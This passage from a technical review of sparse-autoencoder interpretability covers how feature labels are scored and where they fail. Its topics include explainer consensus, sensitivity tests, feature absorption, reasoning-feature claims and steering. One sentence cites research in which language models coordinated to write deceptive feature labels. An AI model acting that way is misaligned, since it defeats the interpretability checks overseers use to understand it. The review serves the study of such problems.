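| Qwen | Random | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Qwen | Harder | 0.411 | 0.633 |
| Mistral | Random | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| Mistral | Harder | 0.629 | 0.619 |

With Qwen as explainer, the new SAE is clearly better on both kinds of passage. With Mistral, it is better on random passages but not on harder ones. The choice of language models can also change the scores considerably. In the first column, the same features scored 0.470 with one arrangement and 0.665 with the other.

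The usefulness of harder negatives depends on the rule that selects them. This study took passages from features with similar decoder vectors, but two such features can respond to quite different text, and then the passages are not especially hard. McCann's rule addresses this more directly by comparing the texts that activate each feature.

A label may score low on harder negatives because it is too broad, or because the SAE divided a concept so arbitrarily that no sensible label could separate the two resulting features.

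### Separating a faulty feature from a faulty label

DECODE, an interactive tool from Kim and colleagues, helps people decide whether a problem comes from the SAE or the explainer. For each feature, it shows 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the activation range, and rival labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has three scores. Llama produces the fuzzing and detection scores, and the third score uses embeddings to compare the label's meaning with that of activating and inactive passages.

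The tool also measures how similar the explainers' labels are. It splits the labels into phrases and groups those with similar meanings. Each label has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group's total weight counts in full if all three explainers contributed to it, by half if two did, and not at all if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of these counted weights divided by three. Suppose Llama and Gemini each write "missing items" and "legal text", while GPT writes only "absence". The group about absence has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, all of which counts. The group about legal text has a weight of 1, half of which counts. The consensus score is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

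An expert who tried the tool took feature 10361, from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, through all three of its stages:

1. **Structural soundness.** The expert compares features that have similar decoder vectors. If two of them divide one concept without a clear boundary, they belong in the category *incoherent splitting*, which is a fault of the SAE. Feature 10361 passed this stage.
2. **Explanation adequacy.** The expert decides whether the labels fit the activating passages. If they do, the feature is *well-explained*. The explainers had agreed on "missing" for feature 10361, but the expert found few matches in the passages and marked the feature for revision.
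3. **Failure attribution.** The expert looks for what went wrong. *Missed syntax* means that the labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix, and *missed context* means that they omit a shared topic or tone. Both are faults of the explainer. *Noisy activation* means that the passages have no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the SAE. On a closer look at feature 10361, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express absence in other words, and changed the category to *well-explained*.

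Another pair of features shows why the first stage is necessary. Feature 13143 activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 activated on "state". The first feature therefore seemed to cover words that start with "sta", with the arbitrary exception of "state". Each label fitted its feature well enough, so the fault appeared only when an expert compared the two sets of examples.

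### The case study on 16,384 features

Three experts each used DECODE to sort all 16,384 features of this SAE. In about two hours, each assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on the expert's decisions then sorted the rest, using label scores, consensus and activation statistics. The totals were:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
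| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Noisy activation accounts for 84% to 89% of the failures in each of the three sessions. If this is right, better explainer prompts would fix only a small share of them, and the SAE would need retraining. The experts' decisions show a similar pattern, but the tool had not chosen those features at random.

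To check the categories, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. An author and a language model recategorised them without seeing the experts' decisions. The team measured agreement with this set by macro-F1, the average F1 over the five categories, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Automatic rules based on the tool's default thresholds scored 0.36, and the individual experts' sessions scored 0.37 to 0.41. Combining all three experts' decisions raised the score to 0.62.

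The automatic rules differ little from a single expert overall, but they are much worse at identifying features with noisy activation. They identified only 10% of these features and classed 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. A researcher who relied on label scores alone would therefore accept many features that have no coherent pattern.

The classifiers' decisions scored 0.23 to 0.29, well below the experts' 0.60 to 0.65. The test is difficult for the classifiers because the tool deliberately sends people ambiguous features. Even so, these results support the broad finding about noisy activation much better than they support any individual category. The reference set also reflects one author's judgement, so it is not an independent record of the right answers.

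### When explainers share an error

DECODE treats agreement between explainers as evidence that a label is reliable, much as researchers do when several people code the same interviews. This works best when the explainers make mistakes independently. If each of three explainers has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake, all three will make it only 0.8% of the time. But if the mistake comes from examples they have all seen, they may make it together 20% of the time, and the consensus score will be high when they do.

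In the earlier two-topic case, three explainers given only the 20 strongest activations would all describe topic A and miss the far more common topic B. DECODE reduces this risk by giving Llama examples from the whole activation range. The GPT and Gemini labels come from Neuronpedia, where the explainers received different inputs, and this may also make their mistakes less alike. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may miss the same patterns.

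The scores are not fully independent of the labels either, because Llama both writes labels and scores them. If it misunderstands a phrase when it writes a label, it may make the same mistake when it scores one. Kim and colleagues argue that classifying passages leaves less room for bias than asking for an opinion on a label's quality. They also cite research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. In that extreme case, agreement between labels and scores would not be evidence that the labels are accurate.

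Agreement can also influence people. The expert who marked feature 10361 for revision had read the consensus phrase "missing" before looking at the passages, and searched for it too literally. That expert later reversed two more decisions of the same kind, while the two experts who studied the passages first reversed none. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that people form their own interpretation before seeing the consensus.

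Explainers can disagree even when nothing is wrong with their labels. If a feature responds to both cats and cars, one explainer may write "cats" and another "cars", and each would be describing part of it correctly. The consensus score would be low, and because DECODE has no category for polysemantic features, an expert might well choose "noisy activation". One of the experts wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature activated, which would test an interpretation on examples that no explainer had seen.

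## Testing a feature on newly written inputs

Activating examples do not show which similar texts a feature misses. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages about watermelons. One feature activates on all of them and another on only 200, and neither activates on anything else. Twenty activating examples for either feature would all be about watermelons, and an explainer would probably label both "watermelon".

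The label's precision would be 1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. But an overly broad label, like "stop" in the earlier example, also has low precision, even if the feature works reliably. One way to separate these cases is to test the feature without the label, on new texts that resemble its examples. The feature's sensitivity is the probability that such a text activates it.

### Ten new texts per feature

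Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated this test in four steps:

1. They search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate the feature, and keep the active token with the ten tokens on either side.
2. They choose 15 of these excerpts. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong activations.
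3. They show the excerpts to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new texts like them.
4. They run the new texts through the network and count the share that activate the feature.

For a watermelon feature, a real example described someone eating 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting, and a new text listed the ingredients of a sorbet. The prompt contains no label. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, probably because some labels were too general. The new texts rarely copied the examples. About 3.1% of pairs of a new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens, compared with 3.7% of pairs of real examples.

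The researchers applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but a good label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. Across all tested features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

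Ten texts give a rough estimate for any single feature. If a share *p̂* of *n* texts activate it, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for its true sensitivity is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If five of the ten texts activate the feature, the interval is about 0.24 to 0.76. If all ten do, it is still 0.72 to 1. With 50 activations in 100 texts, the interval would narrow to 0.40 to 0.60. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that the texts are independent and all ten come from one response by one language model.

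Chance could therefore account for some of the 82 features. If all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less on ten texts. Practically none would score 0.2 or less, so the 23 features that scored this low are better evidence that a feature can have a good label and still fail to activate on most of the texts the label seems to describe.

### Bad texts or insensitive features

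A new text could also fail to activate a feature because the language model imitated the examples poorly. To check this, Tian and colleagues had annotators compare 102 texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The check included only features with label scores of at least 0.9. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated only one of the failed texts as unrelated, and rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

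This is good evidence that most of the failed texts were fair tests, although one of the researchers helped with the ratings and 24 real texts make a small control group. It does not show that the feature behaves arbitrarily. A feature might respond only to watermelons with a price, and the language model and the annotators might both miss that every example mentions one. The feature would then be consistent, and people would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the examples. Varying the price and the fruit separately would distinguish this case from arbitrary behavior.

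The results also describe only a selected group of features, since the researchers sampled 10,000 and kept 2,061. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens or stayed inactive on more than a tenth of their shortened excerpts. The second filter is sensible, because a feature that needs a long context would fail on short new texts regardless of their content. But together the two filters leave mostly common features that respond to nearby words, and the test gives no information about the other four-fifths of the sample.

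Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, and it remained after controlling for how often features activate. The filters removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature SAEs, so the averages come from differently selected groups. If the excluded features are less reliable than the rest, the true gap is wider than the reported one.

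A feature can have high sensitivity without being specific. The feature with a label about climate change is active on over 96% of tokens, so it would get a nearly perfect score. The test also counts a barely positive activation the same as a strong one. It should therefore be paired with a test on texts that should not activate the feature.

### When one feature takes over from another

One reason for low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its description because a more specific feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a clear case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 activates on most tokens that start with "s", and a reader of its examples would label it "starts with S". But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates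 instead.

The model still has the information that "short" starts with "s". The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise words that start with "s" from the model's internal vectors, which gave them a "starts with S" direction. The decoder vector of feature 1085 points only slightly in this direction, about a fifth as much as that of feature 6510. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes roughly the same amount in this direction. Removing feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the word's first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect after the researchers took out the part of its decoder vector that points in the "starts with S" direction.

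Absorption occurs because SAE training rewards using few features. Let the direction (1, 0) represent "starts with S" and (0, 1) represent everything else about the word "short", so that the model's vector for "short" is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

| Solution | Active features | Activations | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
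| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions reproduce (1, 1), apart from rounding. The second uses one feature instead of two and has a lower sum of activations, which is a common training penalty. It only requires the general feature to be inactive on "short". An encoder vector of (1, −1) achieves this, since its dot product is 0 with (1, 1) and 1 with (1, 0), the vector for an ordinary word that starts with "s". The general feature's decoder vector is still (1, 0), so a label based on the decoder would not include the exception.

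Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second could occur only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first direction activated only when the second was absent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C²R* that, for a simplified pair of features, both the sum penalty and a fixed limit on the number of active features favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good.

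Specific features can fall silent too. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a text in which several members of a family are active, such as apple, banana and pear, and an SAE that may represent them all with one feature for fruit. In its model, the switch happens when the penalty per active feature reaches

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

where *k* is the number of active members and α measures how much each differs from the shared direction. Using one feature saves the penalty on *k* − 1 features but loses *k* details, each of size α². With three fruits and α = 0.5, the shared feature becomes cheaper once the penalty exceeds 0.375. An "apple" feature with excellent examples might then miss an apple in a fruit salad.

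Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested for Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2, and more of it in SAEs with many features or few active ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general features do not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. It therefore misses cases where the general features are only weakened or where several other features take their place.

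The ten-text test can easily miss such exceptions. If a "starts with S" feature failed to activate on 5% of words starting with S, a random sample of ten such words would have about a 60% chance of including none of the exceptions. Testing a systematic list of words is better, but it requires a concept whose members are known. This makes it well suited to first letters but not to harmful requests, since nobody has a complete list of those.

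Jin and colleagues propose a change to training that discourages features with similar decoder vectors from sharing one concept. They report that this reduces absorption without worsening reconstruction. Their theoretical guarantee requires a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

### Losing a place among the active features

TopK SAEs keep only the *k* features with the highest encoder scores for each input and set the rest to zero. A feature's activation can therefore fall to zero even if its own score hardly changes. Suppose *k* is 2 and the three highest scores are 5.00, 3.02 and 3.00. Rewording the input changes them to 5.00, 2.98 and 3.01. The second feature has lost only about 1% of its score, but it now ranks third, so its activation falls from 3.02 to zero.

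Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this with paraphrases. In one case, a feature ranked 128th in an SAE with a limit of 128, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th. The researchers then trained SAEs for GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three limits, in every combination, and measured how often rarely active features survived a paraphrase:

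| Limit on active features | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a gap under 0.01 at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Changing the dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Allowing more active features makes them less reliable, probably because the extra places go to weaker features whose scores are so close that a small change can reorder them. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

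These results appear to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that average sensitivity rose with the number of active features and fell with dictionary size, but the two tests sample different activations. Tian and colleagues imitated mostly strong examples, which tend to lie far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues included every activation of a feature, however weak. Raising the limit on active features can make a feature more reliable on typical examples and also add weak activations that easily disappear.

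The paraphrase test is also limited because Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas displays normally show activations on single tokens. The measured sensitivity also depends on the texts. For one SAE, the sensitivity of rare features was 0.585 on the first set of paraphrases and 0.467 on a larger set. A training method that keeps features above their closest competitors raised sensitivity on the larger set to 0.555, but it did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

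A fixed limit causes a further problem when inputs combine several properties. If an SAE always has exactly 50 active features and the word "yellow" adds five to the representation of a shovel, five others must become inactive. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point this out in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, but they also found large losses of features in SAEs without such a limit. They compared the features active on the noun in phrases like "This is a shovel" with those active when one to five adjectives preceded it. Typically 20% to 60% of the original features disappeared, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

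Absorption might explain some of these losses, with a feature for yellow tools replacing one for tools. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because they saw similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. The model computes the noun's vector to predict the following words, so it need not keep a full list of the object's properties there. Whatever the cause, displayed examples of a feature on plain nouns may not predict how it responds to the same nouns in longer descriptions.

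### Supposed reasoning features

A feature's label can also seem right because its examples share both a meaning and a few words. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on worked solutions with those on ordinary text. Worked solutions contain more reasoning, but they also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so the comparison cannot show whether a feature responds to the reasoning or to the phrases.

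Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove the claim that such features capture reasoning. They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and in each they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from web text. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these tokens, typically three, into unrelated passages of 64 tokens. In some versions they inserted short phrases, or added the words that usually come before the token.

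The researchers report that 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active, including those with small effects. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average activations with and without the inserted tokens, divided by the standard deviation. Effects of at least 0.2 counted as small, and those of at least 0.8 as large. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread, a passage with inserted tokens would have a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time at *d* = 0.2, and 71% of the time at *d* = 0.8. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the candidates had large effects.

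Each feature's result is also the strongest effect among several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a large effect more likely. Still, up to two-thirds of the candidates showed large effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features respond only to reasoning.

The second stage examined 248 features that had shown no appreciable effect. Gemini 3 Pro read each feature's examples, guessed what the feature responded to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature to more than half its highest recorded level. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the argument but reduced the activation to below 5% of that level. The search ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had three of each.

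None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of "We are given". A person who saw only the top examples would have found real reasoning in every example.

This standard is very strict. The ten-text test estimates a feature's average performance, whereas the search looks for its worst cases. A feature that stayed active on 90% of paraphrases would still fail three times in about 30 attempts, even if the paraphrases weren't chosen to make it fail. A useful control would be to run the same search on a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as the one for Arabic script. The result also depends on what Gemini classifies as reasoning, because Gemini wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement.

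Ma and colleagues suggest that SAEs might favour familiar phrases because a phrase can have one stable direction, while the reasoning around it varies and spreads over many. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 in one direction and the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of 100 others. The two parts have equal length, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the sparsity penalty lowers every value by 0.15, with a floor of zero, the phrase keeps 0.85 and all 100 of the reasoning values become zero.

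The argument concerns an idealised SAE, and the researchers do not conclude that language models lack internal representations of reasoning. Information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or one feature may respond to both a phrase and some aspect of the reasoning. Their evidence counts against labelling a single feature "reasoning" only because its examples contain reasoning.

### Pairs that separate words from meaning

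A fairer test of such a label changes the words and the meaning separately. Suppose a feature's examples all show someone noticing a mistake and correcting it, and all contain the word "wait". Four short texts cover the possible combinations:

| Text | Contains "wait" | Corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 54. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56. | Yes | Yes |
| The total is 54. That is wrong, because 7 × 8 is 56. | No | Yes |
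| Wait for bus 56, which stops at gates 7 and 8. | Yes | No |
| Bus 56 stops at gates 7 and 8. | No | No |

A feature for corrections should activate on the first two texts, and a feature for the word "wait" should activate on the first and third. A feature that activates only on the first may need both the word and the correction. If a feature activates on both the third text and the fourth, which is a control, the cause could be the numbers or the bus, so activation on the third would not be evidence about "wait".

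One set of four texts proves little, because any rewriting changes more than one thing. The second text replaces "wait" with "that is wrong", which could be another phrase the feature responds to. A tester should write many sets on different subjects, with several replacements for each phrase. People who don't know the activations should check that each rewrite keeps or removes the meaning as intended. The tester should also choose the feature, and how high an activation counts as a detection, before looking at the results, because one of thousands of features may pass by luck.

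*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies this design to five types of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking. It fixes the features and cutoffs in advance, then calculates two rates. Cue-free recall is the share of passages a feature still detects when the telltale words are gone but the reasoning remains. Cue-only rejection is the share it correctly ignores when the words remain but the reasoning is gone.

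For backtracking, a feature from an SAE trained on chunks of text had a cue-free recall of 66%, missing about a third of the reworded passages. Features from two SAEs trained on single tokens had a recall below 5%. The low results agree with what Ma and colleagues found, but the high one suggests that the failure is not inevitable for every kind of SAE.

The researchers also average the two rates into one score, which can make a useless feature hard to recognize. A feature that never activates has a cue-free recall of 0% and a cue-only rejection of 100%, while one that always activates has the reverse. Both average 50%, so telling them apart requires the separate rates.

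A feature may be working properly even if it stops activating on paraphrases. The feature that activates on "freind" and "adress" should stop when someone corrects the spelling, and a feature for the word "wait" should stop when the word is removed. The label for such a feature needs to describe the wording, and the pairs show which wording to include.

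## Testing what a vector does to the output

A feature's activating examples show which inputs turn it on. Its decoder vector determines what it adds to the model's computation, and later layers convert that addition into a change in the next word. A label can therefore describe a feature's inputs correctly but be wrong about its effect on the output.

### One feature, two labels

Suppose a model's internal vector has two entries. The first is high when the text is about tourism, and the second is high when a place name is likely to come next. The model has two possible next words, and it uses the first entry as the logit for "hotel" and the second as the logit for "Malibu". A feature has the encoder vector (1, 0) with no bias, and the decoder vector (0, 1).

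If the vector for some text is (3, 3), the feature's activation is 3 and it contributes (0, 3). Changing the activation has these effects:

| Feature's activation | Internal vector | "hotel" | "Malibu" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unchanged) | (3, 3) | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | (3, 0) | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | (3, 5) | 12% | 88% |

The activating examples would all be about tourism, so an explainer would label the feature "tourism". The table suggests "place names" instead. Removing the feature to stop the model from writing about tourism would make "hotel" more likely.

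The two labels can differ even if the encoder and decoder vectors are the same. If both were (1, 0) and the model used the first entry as the logit for "Malibu", the examples would still be about tourism and the effect would still be to promote a place name. This matters because the two vectors are closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a real feature of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. It responds to "tourism", and strengthening it promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". They used a language model to write and test separate input and output labels for 250 features, and both labels passed for 215. The two labels expressed the same concept for 29.3% of the 215 and different but related concepts for 63.7%. For the other 7.0%, the evidence did not establish any connection. One feature in this last group responds to "progress" and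 promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

These shares depend on a strict definition of sameness. One feature responds to legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted." Liu and colleagues counted what it responds to and what it promotes as two different meanings, but many readers would accept "law" as a label for both.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers can intervene on a feature or neuron in three main ways:

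- Ablation sets the activation to zero, or to its average, and measures what the output loses.
- Activation patching replaces the activation with its value on another input, and checks whether the output changes to match that input.
- Steering raises or lowers the activation, or adds the decoder vector directly, and records which outputs become more likely.

A test of a vector's effect on the output needs a suitable comparison. To ablate an SAE feature, researchers often encode the model's vector, set the feature to zero and decode the result. Because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, the decoded vector would differ from the original even without the edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that encodes and decodes without changing any feature. Suppose the logit of the correct word is 10 in the original model,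 9.2 after plain reconstruction and 9 after ablation. Ablating the feature lowers the logit by 0.2, and the SAE's error accounts for the other 0.8.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares setting a feature to zero, its mean and several higher values on multiple-choice questions. For a rare feature, zero and the mean are nearly the same. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 on those tokens, has an overall mean of 0.05. But if a neuron is usually near 2, setting it to zero may give later layers a value they rarely receive, which could itself cause the damage. The paper intervenes on up to ten test questions where the feature is most active, so its measured effects, like top-activating examples, describe strong activations.

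An ablation can also lower accuracy on concepts other than the target. To account for this, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average drop in accuracy on other concepts from the drop on the target concept. If removing features for sports news lowers accuracy by 40 points on sports and 35 on other subjects, the score is 5.

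They used this kind of score to compare SAE features with neurons. When they set all the relevant units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they weakened each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target concept, SAE features did better in 38 of 40. Testing only full ablation would have suggested that SAE features offer no more precise control than neurons.

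Steering adds the problem of choosing a strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Qwen3-1.7B feature whose top examples suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the feature's decoder direction reduced disclaimers, although the label implies it would increase them. At a strength of 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, and at 1,000 no disclaimers remained.

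Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A similar switch in Gemma 2 2B, from disclaimers to a collective "we", left the text coherent on every measure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent switch. This is weak evidence that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed. The usual checks for loops and abnormal length can miss such a breakdown. In some cases they flagged no text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

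### Scoring a label by the change it predicts

Paulo and colleagues turned steering into a test of labels, called intervention scoring. They generate text from the same prompts with and without the intervention, and a language model estimates how probable the label *z* is after reading each text. The score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big].$$

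If the label's probability is 0.01 after the altered text and 0.001 after the ordinary text, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A label that fits both texts equally well scores zero, even if it describes them correctly.

A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to label but would reveal little about the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, using KL divergence to measure how far each one moves the model's next-token probabilities from their usual values. In Gemma 2 9B, labels for real features scored higher than both labels for a randomly initialised SAE and labels assigned to the wrong features.

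Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The fuzzing scores were for labels describing each feature's inputs, while the intervention scores were for separate labels describing its effects, so the correlation does not mean that a label with a good fuzzing score predicts the wrong effect. It suggests that other features, like the reputation feature mentioned earlier, have effects that are easier to describe than their inputs.

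### Confident labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI published labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best of these labels described the neurons' activations and whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's answers.

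The test of activations used 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and the researchers placed them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fitted the label.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the fitting phrases failed to activate the neuron and half of the activating text did not fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The test counted any activation above zero, however faint, which probably lowered recall, but the weekday label was still wrong about Thursday.

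Huang and colleagues used activation patching for the causal test. The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. While it processed this prompt, they replaced the activations of chosen neurons with the values those neurons had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals.

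Researchers patched a growing share of a layer's neurons, selecting them by the score of a relevant label, at random, or by how closely their activation tracked the relevant words. Patching neurons chosen by label changed the answers about as often as patching random ones, except on numbers, where labels did better than chance but far worse than selection by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer.

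Selecting neurons by activation is also correlational, so the poor result for labels doesn't mean that activations contain no information about a neuron's role. The labels and their scores apparently left out much of that information. The comparison is a little uneven, since the activation method used words from the test inputs. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer, but this may be because the model spreads each concept over hundreds of neurons. Their results are for neurons in an old model and may not hold for SAE features.

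### Labels written from a feature's output

An explainer can also work from a feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave GPT-4o mini three kinds of evidence:

- Activating examples, mostly the strongest ones.
- Vocabulary projection, which applies the model's output layer directly to the feature's vector and lists the 50 tokens with the highest logits and the 50 with the lowest.
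- Token change, which holds the feature at a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

Vocabulary projection takes a single matrix multiplication, but it skips all the layers between the feature and the output. It worked less well for features in early layers, which have more layers after them. Token change includes those layers and is a real intervention.

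The study covered about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random features separately and generated 12 texts with each. GPT-4o mini then picked the set of texts that best matched the label. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

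Labels from examples typically did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 it gained 6 to 10 points over the best single source. The best labels matched the right texts only about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, and 45% to 50% of the time for features of the MLP layers, which contribute part of each addition.

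Both tests are lenient towards broad labels. The input test only requires activation to be higher on average, and the two random features in the output test may be unrelated to the subject.

To see how the input and output labels differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read them for 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For the other 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

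Evidence about a feature's output can help find text that activates it when no examples are available. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, and created as many as 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it affects and from its output labels. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Most successful prompts were just the marker that opens a text, followed by one token. Because the researchers tried so many prompts, some may have activated the features by chance.

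The better source of labels may also depend on the layer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) steers strongly with a feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measures how well the effect on the output matches the tokens the feature's vector points to. In two Gemma 2 models, high scores on this measure appear in later layers, while high scores for matching the input appear in early ones.

### Features whose meaning matches their role

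Some features affect the output in the way their meaning suggests. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to particular attention heads, which use the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. Makelov et al. therefore had good evidence of what the features should represent before they trained any SAE.

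They first built reference features from labelled sentences. The vector for the answer "Mary" is the average output of a head when the answer is Mary, minus its average over all sentences. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, they edit the head's output *a*:

$$a' = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Anna}}.$$

They then compared the model's next word with the word it produced after they patched in the real vector from a sentence about Anna. With the reference features, they could precisely edit one property at a time, so the features' meanings matched their causal roles.

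Makelov and colleagues tested whether they could make the same edits by removing one SAE feature and adding another. They also measured how much of the original vector each edit removed, because replacing the whole vector would succeed trivially. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, another recent design, came close to the reference features. The basic design did markedly worse, and a control with a frozen random decoder did worse still.

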